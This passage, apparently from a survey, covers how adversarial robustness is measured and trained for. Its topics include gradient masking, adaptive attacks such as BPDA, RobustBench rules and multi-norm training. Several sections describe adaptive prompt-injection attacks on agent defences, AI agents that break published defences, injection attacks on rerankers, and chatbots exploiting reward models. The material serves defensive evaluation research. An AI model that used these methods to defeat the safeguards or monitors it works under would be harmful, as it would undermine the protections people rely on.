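Melis and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison on one network design at 8/255. With adversarial training, the network had 73.6% clean accuracy and 42.0% under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. With AD-CERT, it had 53.7% clean accuracy, 36.7% under AutoAttack and 35.8% certified accuracy. Even if every image were attacked, the certified network would be the better choice only if AutoAttack had missed errors on more than 6.2% of images for the adversarially trained network. The case for the certified network is weaker when some images are not attacked, because its clean accuracy is 19.9 points lower. At this perturbation budget, training for a certified bound is useful mainly when someone needs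 a proof of robustness.

The case for training on a bound is stronger for small budgets and for short, explicit lists of word swaps. Jia and colleagues' method lowered clean accuracy by eight points but guaranteed 74% accuracy against all allowed swaps, while a normally trained model had 8% accuracy under attack. A proof also still holds when attackers get more computing power, which steadily raises the success rate of searches such as GCG.

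But a proof covers only the changes on the list. SAFER certified 87% of IMDB reviews with BERT, yet in Li and colleagues' benchmark it averaged 39% accuracy on film reviews against attackers who used their own synonym lists and could misspell words. Enlarging the list to cover every word an attacker might use loosens the bound and may add words that change the correct label. No one can list all the paraphrases of a text, so these methods offer little protection against an attacker who rewrites whole sentences.

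Certificates can also help after training, because checking that a prediction is stable doesn't require knowing the correct label. A moderation system could act automatically on posts whose predictions are certified and send the others to a person. With Jia and colleagues' CNN, at most about a quarter of the film reviews would go to a person, and the check takes five milliseconds per review. With smoothing at 100,000 predictions per text, checking would be practical only for a few important decisions.

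## Checking that measured robustness is real

Most robust classifiers have no certificate, so the only evidence that they are robust is that the attacks tried against them failed. Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound, because a correctly classified image counts as robust unless an attack finds a perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel it. Computing exact robust accuracy within a norm budget is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) note in the paper introducing the *RobustBench* leaderboard.

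### How far a better search can lower the figure

Shirian and colleagues' ImageNet tests showed that an L1 attack with no cap on single values can miss harmful changes that the same attack finds under a cap. The attack's success rate was 15 percentage points higher with a cap of 32/255 than without one, so the uncapped search missed errors on at least 15% of the images. On another network, running the attack five times instead of once raised its success rate from 88.7% to 92.4%, which cut the share of images that seemed robust by about a third, from 11.3% to 7.6%.

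Different attacks cause errors on different images, so testers should combine the results image by image. Suppose attack A causes errors on 40 of 100 images and attack B on 35, with 15 images in both groups. Robust accuracy is 60% against A and 65% against B, but the classifier labels only 40 images correctly under both attacks. Averaging the two results would give 62.5%, which does not correspond to any real attacker. Croce and colleagues list this kind of averaging among the faults of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC.

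### Gradient masking and its signs

A gradient-based search misses nearby damaging inputs when the gradients don't point toward them. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes how a model's designers can cause this problem, called gradient masking, intentionally or not, by removing the gradients, shrinking them or adding noise.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine uncertified defences from one leading conference, all said to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the original perturbation budgets.

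They also list five signs of masking:

| Sign | Why a working search would not show it | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| One step does more damage than many | many small steps should improve on one large step | the longer search gets stuck at a poor local maximum |
| A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one | an attacker with the weights can ignore them and run the black-box attack | the gradients are missing or misleading |
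| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget | the attacker could swap in a picture of something else | the attack is failing and needs repair |
| Random sampling finds errors that the gradient search misses | random draws rarely find harmful changes to thousands of pixels | the gradients are of little use near the image |
| A much larger budget causes few extra errors | the larger set contains many more harmful changes | the search cannot use the extra room |

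The third sign has two versions, which differ in how far accuracy should fall at large budgets. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) takes its checks from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 set of guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, and expects accuracy to fall to the level of random guessing. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture into the same grey square. The classifier must then give them all the same label, so its accuracy on CIFAR-10 can be no higher than 10%. A budget of 1 lets the attacker turn a picture into any other picture, so accuracy should fall to zero.

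These signs can expose a bad test, but their absence doesn't prove that a test is good. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported that multi-step attacks did more damage than single-step ones, and white-box attacks more than black-box ones, and concluded that the defence did not mask gradients. But RobustBench lists a network trained with this defence at 0.28% robust accuracy. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reported the same two results, and also found that accuracy fell steadily to zero as the perturbation budget grew. Its larger network has 58.04% robust accuracy on RobustBench, and no later attack there has lowered the figure. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers have come to treat the five signs as a sufficient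 test, although some models that mask gradients show none of them.

A model that masks its gradients can still have some robustness. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found signs of masking in two published defences, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation. Both still classify about 36% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack.

### AutoAttack and the rules of RobustBench

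AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the ones before:

1. PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with step sizes that adjust automatically.
2. The same search on a rescaled margin, the difference of logits ratio.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary to a chosen wrong label.
4. Square Attack, which changes random square regions, keeps the changes that help and uses no gradients.

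The second attack deals with a simple way to mask gradients. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a score of 5 and two wrong labels 3 and 1. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no prediction, but the probability of the correct label becomes so close to 1 that a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds it to exactly 1. Cross-entropy and its gradient are then zero. The difference of logits ratio, in its basic form, is

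$$-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{j\neq y} z_j}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where z_y is the score of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. It equals −0.5 both before and after the multiplication, so the search still has a gradient to follow.

AutoAttack needs no tuning, which makes scores comparable and leaves less room for a defence's developers to choose a weak setting. Croce and colleagues run it themselves on submitted models. They require a public paper and a copy of the trained network, and they exclude three kinds of classifier:

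- Classifiers whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, for example because they round their inputs, since gradient attacks cannot start.
- Classifiers that make random choices, since the same image may get different labels on different runs and the gradients are noisy.
- Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each input, since backpropagating through the solution is difficult or very slow.

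The rules exclude models for which Croce and colleagues know of no reliable standard test, so an excluded defence may still be robust. Randomised smoothing, for example, breaks the second rule but comes with a proof of robustness.

AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of models that meet the rules, so it prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. This automatically checks for the second sign in the table.

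### Building an adaptive attack

In an adaptive attack, the attacker examines the defence's code for the step that stops an ordinary search, works around it and checks that the loss now rises. Athalye and colleagues developed or adapted a technique for each of three common obstacles.

Some defences process the image with a step g that has no useful gradient, such as rounding every pixel to one of eight brightness levels. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real step on the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth substitute on the backward pass. Rounding leaves the image almost unchanged, so the attacker can treat g as if it did nothing:

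$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

Here f is the rest of the classifier and x̂ is the current image. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the search needs more steps, but the errors tend to average out. Using the substitute on the forward pass too works far worse or not at all, because the search then attacks a different classifier.

Other defences transform the image at random, for example by resizing it, so a perturbation that works at one size may fail at another. Expectation over transformation attacks these defences by averaging the gradient over many random versions of the image at every step to maximise the expected loss.

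A third group of defences runs a long optimisation on each image before classifying it, and the gradient vanishes or explodes as it passes back through those steps. The attacker can instead search over another variable z, with x = h(z), choosing h so that the optimisation leaves h(z) unchanged. The gradient then only has to pass through the classifier f and h.

These methods cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences that masked gradients, when tested without any adversarial training their designers had added. The seventh kept 55% accuracy. The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training. One was Mądry and colleagues' method, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack has since lowered their network's accuracy only to 44%.

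### Four corrected scores

Of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench in April 2026, four had lost more than one percentage point to attacks stronger than AutoAttack. Three of them add a component to a network that is also on the leaderboard, so it is possible to compare the two:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Network without the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
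| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | – |

MeanSparse replaces internal values that lie close to their average with the average. Small changes to those values then have no effect, and the gradient through them is zero. The stronger test kept AutoAttack's two versions of PGD but added BPDA, which gives the attack an approximate gradient to follow where the true gradient is zero.

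The neural ODE defence adds a block that moves the network's internal values towards stable points by solving a differential equation. This can shrink the gradients that pass through the block. The stronger test was a transfer attack. It ran PGD on the original network, which lacks the block, and then fed the resulting images to the defended network.

In all three comparisons, the added component seemed to raise robust accuracy by 1.0 to 4.7 points under AutoAttack, but under the stronger attack the defended network scored 0.6 to 2.4 points below the original. Most of the robustness came from adversarial training of the original network, and the component mainly made AutoAttack less effective.

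In a k-winners-take-all network, each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are largest, so the loss jumps and its gradient doesn't reliably show how to increase it. One such network's developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Square Attack alone accounted for more than ten points of the drop, which led Croce and colleagues to add the warning. They then ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, which lowered robust accuracy to 7.40%. Another research group's adaptive attack reduced the robust accuracy of a different k-winners-take-all network to 0.16%.

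Only four scores have changed this much, but this is weaker evidence that the other 95 are accurate than it seems, because the leaderboard relies on volunteers for most adaptive tests. However, most of the best entries use variants of ordinary adversarial training, which leaves gradients that attacks can follow well.

### Measuring every budget at once

AutoAttack tests one budget at a time. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change to each image that causes an error, and the results give robust accuracy at every budget. If the smallest successful changes to three images are 2/255, 5/255 and 9/255, robust accuracy is 67% at a budget of 4/255 and 33% at 8/255.

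Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combined seven such attacks and some variants. They measured cost in queries, counting each forward or backward pass as one. A greedy algorithm repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack brought the measured curve closest, per extra query, to the one from running everything. They used 17 networks to choose the mixture and tested it on 13 others. The table compares the version with 12,000 queries per image with AutoAttack at the standard budgets:

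| Norm | Networks on which it matched or beat AutoAttack | Average difference in measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack is slightly better for the most common test, and it used at most about 7,000 queries per image on the networks tested. The largest drop in measured robust accuracy was from 20.3% to 15.5%, for an ImageNet network under L2 attacks.

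The curves also show that rankings can depend heavily on the chosen budget. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, 17 moved by at least five places as the L2 budget varied. Scionis and colleagues propose ranking networks by the area under the curve, which equals the average size of the smallest successful change, counting already misclassified images as zero. One network that trailed two others by about a point at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 came first by this measure. The average suits a general comparison, but someone who knows the attacker's budget should still check accuracy at that budget.

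All seven attacks in the new mixture rely on gradients, so it cannot reliably test a model that masks its gradients, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge. For k-winners-take-all, the mixture could not replace Square Attack.

### What a text result must state

Text attacks have no equivalent of a fixed norm budget, and small choices in the test can change the reported attack success rate more than a defence does. For example, Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set tighter similarity limits, and most of TextFooler's attacks then failed without any change to the classifiers. A defence tested only with the tighter limits would look excellent next to older results for an undefended model.

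Query limits can change which search succeeds more often. In Yoo and colleagues' experiments with counter-fitted embeddings, particle swarm search succeeded more often than ranked greedy search but used about a hundred times as many queries. Under a limit of 500 queries, the greedy search would probably do better. A low limit also makes any defence that only slows the search down, such as SAFER's voting, look more robust than it is.

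The choice of measure can change which classifier looks more robust. Suppose one classifier has 80% clean accuracy and 40% under attack, while another has 94% and 42%. The attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack causes the classifier to get wrong, is 50% for the first and 55% for the second. The second therefore looks worse, although it is more accurate in both conditions.

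Testing only with fixed attacks can also make a defence look more robust than it is. *AutoDojo* (2026) compared fixed malicious instructions with instructions that a search had adapted to each defence, using the AgentDyn tasks for AI agents. For an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, the adapted instructions raised the attack success rate from 6.6% to 14.8% against one text filter and from 21.4% to 36.6% against another, but made little difference against two defences of other kinds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 chatbot and agent defences with adaptive attacks and exceeded 90% success against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that careless testing has held back work even on small pixel changes, and that the problems studied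 with language models are less clearly defined.

To make a text result interpretable, a report should state:

- the number of texts, and accuracy before and after the attack;
- where the replacement words come from, and whether the defence used the same list;
- every limit on similarity, grammar and number of changes, and whether the search enforced it at each step or only at the end;
- the search method, the query limit and the average number of queries used;
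- whether the attacker saw probabilities or only labels, and could attack the complete defence;
- how many altered texts people checked, and how many kept their correct label.

### AI agents that break published defences

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which is one reason so few defences are tested with one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do the work. It contains 51 implementations of image defences from researchers' own code and 24 simpler ones from a self-study course. An agent receives the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. It breaks a defence if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images falls below half its accuracy on the originals.

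The agent works through four steps: run the defended classifier, make it differentiable, test one FGSM step and extend this to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed the first step for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Most failures therefore happened before the agent had a usable gradient. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written in an outdated version of TensorFlow. An agent of this kind may fail because the code is old, so its failure is poor evidence that the defence is robust. A successful attack is conclusive for the implementation tested, because anyone can check the altered images.

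In the version that Carlini and colleagues published in July 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the simpler ones. All the agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simpler ones. Current models would very likely do better.

Agents have since gone from applying known attacks to designing new ones. In *Claudini* (2026), their white-box attacks on language models beat more than 30 existing methods and also worked on models and tasks they were not designed for. The paper recommends using such agents to test new defences. This would make adaptive tests much easier to obtain, though the results do not cover image classifiers.

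### Judging a claimed result

A reader can check a claim of robustness in this order, starting with what takes the least work:

1. Find the perturbation set, the budget and the attacker's access. Without all three, the number has no clear meaning.
2. Compare the claim with the best published result for the same test. A large lead from a small change in method is more often a weak attack than a breakthrough.
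3. Check that the attack covered the complete system, including any filtering, rounding or voting, and that an input counts as robust only if it survived every attack.
4. Look for the five signs of masking. If one appears, disregard the robust accuracy until someone has repaired the attack.
5. See whether more steps, restarts or queries still lower the figure. If they do, the true value is lower than the one reported.
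6. For images, look for an AutoAttack score and any warning that came with it. For text, look for at least two attacks that draw their edits from different sources.
7. Compare the defence with the same network without its new component, under the same attacks.
8. Read how the adaptive attack dealt with the step most likely to block a search. If there was no such attack, treat the score as provisional.
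9. Check whether the code and weights are public and whether anyone outside the original team has tried to break the defence.

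## Robustness to other kinds of attack, and training on several at once

Robust accuracy, even when measured correctly, covers only one perturbation set, and an attacker may choose changes from another. For a CIFAR-10 image, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows a total change of about 96 across all 3,072 values, eight times the usual L1 budget of 12. But the L1 budget lets an attacker move up to 12 values across their whole range, while the L∞ budget lets each value move by only 3% of it. Neither set contains the other, so a network can withstand every change in one and still fail on the other.

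*Auto-ART* (2026) measured this gap on ten RobustBench models. Accuracy averaged over several norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than accuracy under L∞ attacks, and accuracy under the most damaging norm was 23.5 points lower. The models trained on L∞ changes were consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

### Unforeseen attacks on 48 networks

ImageNet-UA is a benchmark for unforeseen attacks, meaning kinds of attack that were absent from training. For this benchmark, Kang and colleagues designed the JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor attacks described earlier. It also includes their elastic and L1 attacks. They trained 48 networks on 100 of the ImageNet classes, each network against one of eight attacks (these six, L2 and L∞), and then tested every network against all eight.

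Raw accuracies are hard to compare across attacks, because a budget for fog and a budget for warps have no common unit. The score for an attack A therefore compares a network with specialists:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the network's accuracy under attack A at budget ε_k, and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training on A achieved at that budget. If Acc averages 30% over the six budgets and ATA averages 60%, the network's score against A is 50. The overall score is the mean over the six unforeseen attacks.

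Each attack has six budgets because results at a single budget can be misleading. One L2-trained network, for example, seemed to withstand warps well at small budgets but failed at large ones. At the mildest budget, a network trained against that attack is almost as accurate as an ordinary network is on unaltered images. At the harshest, its accuracy falls below 25% or the images start to confuse people.

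The table shows results for networks trained on L∞ changes, L2 changes or both. L2 budgets are for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Training | Budget | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | L2 score | Score on unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞ | 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞ | 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞ | 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
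| L∞ | 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2 | 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2 | 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2 | 18.8 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |
| L∞ and L2 | 8/255 and 9.4 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |
| L∞ and L2 | 16/255 and 18.8 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

Some robustness carries over, since even mild L∞ training triples the score on unforeseen attacks. But raising the L∞ training budget from 8/255 to 32/255 cut the unforeseen score from 42.2 to 31.8. Testing only with L∞ attacks would have missed this drop, because the L∞ score rose from 82.6 to 88.1.

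Training on L2 changes worked better. The best L2-trained network scored 50.7 on unforeseen attacks, and L2 training substantially improved the scores against all of them except fog. One of the six is an L1 attack, though, which is fairly similar to L2. Networks trained against a specific attack each scored above 80 on it, so L2 training still leaves much room for improvement.

Training on L∞ and L2 changes together took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the best unforeseen score by only 0.2. Other pairs did worse. Training on L∞ and L1 together, for example, gave lower scores than training on L1 alone at the same budget.

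In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested five kinds of attack at 32 settings in total. They found that training on strong warps generally raised accuracy under strong warps but lowered it under every other attack. L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than L∞ training under L∞ attacks but higher accuracy under all the others.

Methods that do not search for harmful changes also increased the ImageNet-UA score without lowering clean accuracy. AugMix, which blends several random alterations of each training image, raised a ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised the score from 13.4 to 19.0. Both gains are much smaller than those from adversarial training.

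The 2023 revision by Kaufmann and colleagues replaced the old score with Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy, or UA2. *Position* (2024), a paper on preparing models for new attacks, points out that the revision introduced 18 attacks but tests with only eight of them, at three strengths each, to keep the computation on ImageNet manageable. A good score is therefore evidence of robustness to those eight attacks, but the model may still be vulnerable to others.

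### Token swaps and inserted sentences

Howe and colleagues had seen a limited version of the same problem in text. Training on one suffix attack protected against another suffix attack, but not reliably against attacks that put tokens at the start. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compared less similar attacks, using models that rank texts by score instead of classifying them. These were retrievers, which find passages for a search query, rerankers, which sort those passages, and reward models, which judge a chatbot's answers.

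For rerankers, the main attacks work as follows:

- HotFlip swaps tokens in an irrelevant passage until it ranks first. The search tests 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps.
- Sentence injection puts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage. It counts as successful if the passage's score rises at all.
- Query injection copies the user's query into an irrelevant passage, and succeeds if that passage then ranks first.

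For token swaps and sentence injection, training adds a penalty whenever an altered passage x′ scores higher than the original x:

$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2$$

Here, s is the score and w sets the strength of the penalty. If the original scores 2.0 and the altered version scores 2.5, the penalty is 0.25w. If the altered version scores 1.5, the penalty is zero.

These are the attack success rates for rerankers. The average number of HotFlip steps counts failed attacks as 512.

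| Training | HotFlip | HotFlip steps | Sentence injection | Query injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 62 | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| Random typos and word edits | 95.2% | 106 | 23.0% | 3.05% |
| HotFlip token swaps | 88.3% | 178 | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| One gradient step on embeddings | 97.6% | 76 | 20.1% | 3.29% |
| Injected sentences and queries | 100% | 52 | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| All of these combined | 94.5% | 151 | 0.32% | 0.03% |

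Training on token swaps nearly tripled the number of steps HotFlip needed, but sentence injection succeeded as often as before. Training on injections almost eliminated successful injections, but HotFlip needed slightly fewer steps than against the model without adversarial training. Training on both kept most of both gains and slightly raised the rerankers' average ranking quality, from 61.5 to 62.4 on a 100-point scale.

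The 0.2% was measured on a kind of attack used in training. The test sentences were new but came from the same two collections as the training sentences. HotFlip's high success rates are partly due to its very long search, which Tamber and colleagues chose because shorter searches made the models look more robust than they were.

How well robustness transfers also depends on the model. For reward models, injection training did help against token swaps, raising the average number of HotFlip steps from 94 to 142. Tamber and colleagues then used the reward models to train chatbots. A chatbot trained on a reward model's scores tends to find answers that score well without being good, which works much like an attack, and the reward models had not been trained against it. Another language model judged the resulting chatbots. In one setting, chatbots trained with the combined reward model won 46.3%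 of comparisons against those trained with the ordinary one and lost 42.6%, a small but statistically significant advantage.

### How many inputs survive every attack

Union accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every one of several attacks. The accuracies under the individual attacks limit its range but don't determine it. Suppose three attacks each leave 80 of 100 inputs correctly classified. Union accuracy is 80% if all three cause errors on the same 20 inputs, and 40% if each causes errors on a different 20. Errors on unaltered inputs narrow this range because they count against every attack. If the classifier gets 10 of the 100 inputs wrong without any attack, each attack adds only 10 more errors, so union accuracy is at least 60%.

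Errors under attacks in different norms overlap almost completely. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network with accuracies of 43.4%, 37.2% and 51.1% under L∞, L2 and L1 attacks. Its union accuracy is 37.1%, 0.1 points below the lowest of the three. Strengthening such a network against any norm but its weakest would barely raise its union accuracy. The overlap may well be smaller for attacks that have less in common, such as patches and warps.

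Some papers use "union" differently. *Generalist++* (2025) defines "union robustness" as the average of the accuracies under L∞ and L2 attacks, which can be much higher than the share of inputs that survive both.

### Training on three norms

The simplest ways to train on K perturbation sets S₁ to S_K are to minimise the average of the K worst-case losses or the largest of them:

$$\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_{\delta\in S_k} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_\theta \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{k}\,\max_{\delta\in S_k} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

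If an image's losses under three attacks are 0.2, 0.4 and 3.0, the average is 1.2, and lowering any one of them by 0.1 reduces the average by the same amount. The maximum is 3.0, and it falls only when the loss from the most damaging attack falls. The maximum therefore matches union accuracy more closely. Training on either the average or the maximum requires a separate search in each perturbation set for every image, so using three norms triples the search computation.

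Multi steepest descent (MSD) combines the three searches into one. At each step, it uses the current gradient to compute the best move for each norm, projects each result back into that norm's allowed set, and continues from the result with the highest loss. With ten steps, this takes about ten backward passes instead of 30. The search can also switch norms between steps, which separate searches cannot do.

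Extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT) saves more by using one norm per batch. It trains only on L1 and L∞ changes, usually to fine-tune a network that is already robust in one norm, and it picks the norm with the lower robust accuracy more often. A linear classifier shows why L2 can be left out. By Hölder's inequality, an L1 budget ε₁ shifts the score by at most ε₁‖w‖_∞ and an L∞ budget ε_∞ by at most ε_∞‖w‖₁. If an input's margin m exceeds both shifts, then

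$$\|w\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\|w\|_1\,\|w\|_\infty} \;<\; \frac{m}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_\infty}}$$

so no L2 change of length up to √(ε₁ε_∞) can flip the label either. With ε₁ = 12 and ε_∞ = 8/255, that length is 0.61, which covers the common L2 budget of 0.5. Neural networks are not linear, so for them this is only a reason to expect some protection.

RAMP ("robust method against multiple perturbations"), a 2024 method, discourages the network from gaining robustness in one norm at the expense of another. It adds a penalty if the network gives different outputs for versions of the same image that were attacked in different norms.

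Jin and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, using a small ResNet-18 for each. S2O is their own addition, a penalty that reduces correlations between the network's weights. The L1 budget is 12 throughout.

| Method | Clean, L∞ 2/255 and L2 0.5 | Union | Clean, L∞ 8/255 and L2 1.5 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 87.2% | 55.4% | 83.5% | 25.5% |
| Tramèr and Boneh's joint training (2019) | 85.6% | 56.4% | 74.6% | 35.6% |
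| RAMP | 86.3% | 59.1% | 74.4% | 37.1% |
| RAMP with S2O | 87.1% | 59.9% | 74.9% | 37.5% |

E-AT keeps the most clean accuracy but has the lowest union accuracy. At the larger budgets, it is weakest against L2 attacks, with 25.5% accuracy. In the linear case, robustness to the other two norms would cover an L2 budget of only 0.61, well below the 1.5 used here, so leaving L2 out of training is much riskier at these larger budgets.

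A network protected against three norms is also less accurate against attacks in one norm than it could have been if trained for that norm alone. Jin and colleagues' ResNet-18 with ordinary L∞ training had 82.4% clean accuracy and 47.1% under AutoAttack at 8/255. With RAMP, the figures were 74.4% and 43.4%. Both networks are much smaller than the record-holders, which reach about 75% under AutoAttack.

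### Separate parts for separate norms

A single set of weights may be poorly suited to providing several kinds of robustness. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives a network several versions of its most sensitive layers, called experts, and a small router that picks one version for each input. To obtain the experts with little computation, the method trains one network on L1 changes and another on L∞ changes, then trains a curved path between their weights. Networks near either end of the path are most robust to the type of change used to train that end, while those in between tend to do better against L2 changes.

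On CIFAR-100, with budgets of 12, 0.5 and 8/255 for L1, L2 and L∞, the network with experts in three layers had 18.2% union accuracy, compared with 15.2% for MSD. On 100 ImageNet classes, with budgets of 75, 2.0 and 4/255, it had 39.7%, compared with 35.8% for MSD. Using experts in five layers raised its union accuracy to 19.5% on CIFAR-100 and 42.9% on the ImageNet classes, but using them in seven layers did slightly worse than five and took longer to train.

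Attackers can also exploit the router. Zhang and Wang built an L∞ attack that steers each input to the expert specialised in L1 changes and fools that expert at the same time. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 14.6% under this attack and 19.7% under the standard L∞ test. Union accuracy counts only inputs classified correctly under every attack, so if this attack used the same budget as the standard test, the network's true union accuracy on CIFAR-100 is at most 14.6%, below MSD's 15.2%. On ImageNet, the limit is 38.2%, and the network still scores higher than MSD.

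The targeted attack reduced accuracy more when Zhang and Wang allowed more specialised experts. On ImageNet, their loosest setting had 47.5% accuracy under the standard L∞ test and 15.7% under the targeted attack. Judged by AutoAttack alone, this version would have ranked above the safer one.

### Choosing among 21 attacks

Running three searches per image is practical, but running 21 rarely is. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) sought to train on 21 attacks while using only one at each step. The attacks are L1, L2, L∞, one based on perceived similarity, and 17 image effects such as fog, blur, wood grain and JPEG changes.

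They first measured how the attacks affect one another. Starting from an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, they fine-tuned on each attack in turn for three epochs and recorded how accuracy changed under the others. The resulting matrix of gains and losses has three notable features:

- The losses outweighed the gains when they added up all the entries.
- Training on norm-bounded changes helped against most image effects, while training on most image effects reduced robustness to norm-bounded changes.
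- The influence between two attacks often ran one way. L∞ training helped against L2 changes, but L2 training hurt against L∞ changes.

Training against JPEG attacks did the most harm to robustness against other attacks, while training against Gabor attacks helped against many of them. Some runs lowered robustness to the same attack they trained on, so a few of the results may reflect the instability of such short runs more than a lasting conflict between robustness to different attacks.

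Their method, calibrated adversarial sampling (CAS), treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines while playing them. Each attack v has a reward R_v with two parts. One is how fast the loss under v has recently fallen when training used v. The other is v's share of the credit for changes under the other attacks. If the logarithm of the fog loss fell by 0.2 between two fog steps, and three of the ten steps in that interval used Gabor noise, Gabor noise gets 0.06 of credit. If the fog loss rose, it gets a deduction. CAS turns the reward into a score:

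$$\tilde R_v = e^{\alpha R_v} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N_v}}$$

N is the number of steps so far, N_v is the number of those steps that used attack v, and α is a constant, here 10. The chance of choosing an attack is proportional to its score times an importance weight. The square root term adds more to the scores of rarely chosen attacks, so they still get chosen. After 1,000 steps, it adds 0.37 for an attack chosen 100 times and 1.18 for one chosen ten times.

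The table compares CAS with other ways to fine-tune on the same 21 attacks. Robust accuracy is a weighted average over the attacks, and time is an average over the three collections. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

| Method | Attacks per step | Time | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, robust | SVHN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | – | 82.9% | 33.5% | 16.6% | 40.2% |
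| Random choice | 1 | 2,387 s | 84.6% | 51.4% | 27.5% | 55.9% |
| E-AT, choosing weak spots more often | 1 | 2,391 s | 83.6% | 51.5% | 27.6% | 56.3% |
| CAS | 1 | 2,408 s | 85.3% | 51.8% | 28.0% | 57.8% |
| Average of all gradients | 21 | 47,241 s | 84.6% | 51.5% | 27.4% | 56.3% |
| PCGrad, removing conflicts between gradients | 21 | 47,824 s | 84.4% | 52.1% | 28.1% | 57.6% |

CAS, a bandit method, comes within 0.3 points of PCGrad on every collection in about a twentieth of the time. It saves time by running one attack per step, and choosing that attack at random saves just as much. On CIFAR-10, CAS beats random choice by 0.4 points, about as much as its results vary from one run to the next. Its lead is clearer on SVHN, at 1.9 points. Without the credit for effects on other attacks, its SVHN score falls from 57.8% to 55.8%.

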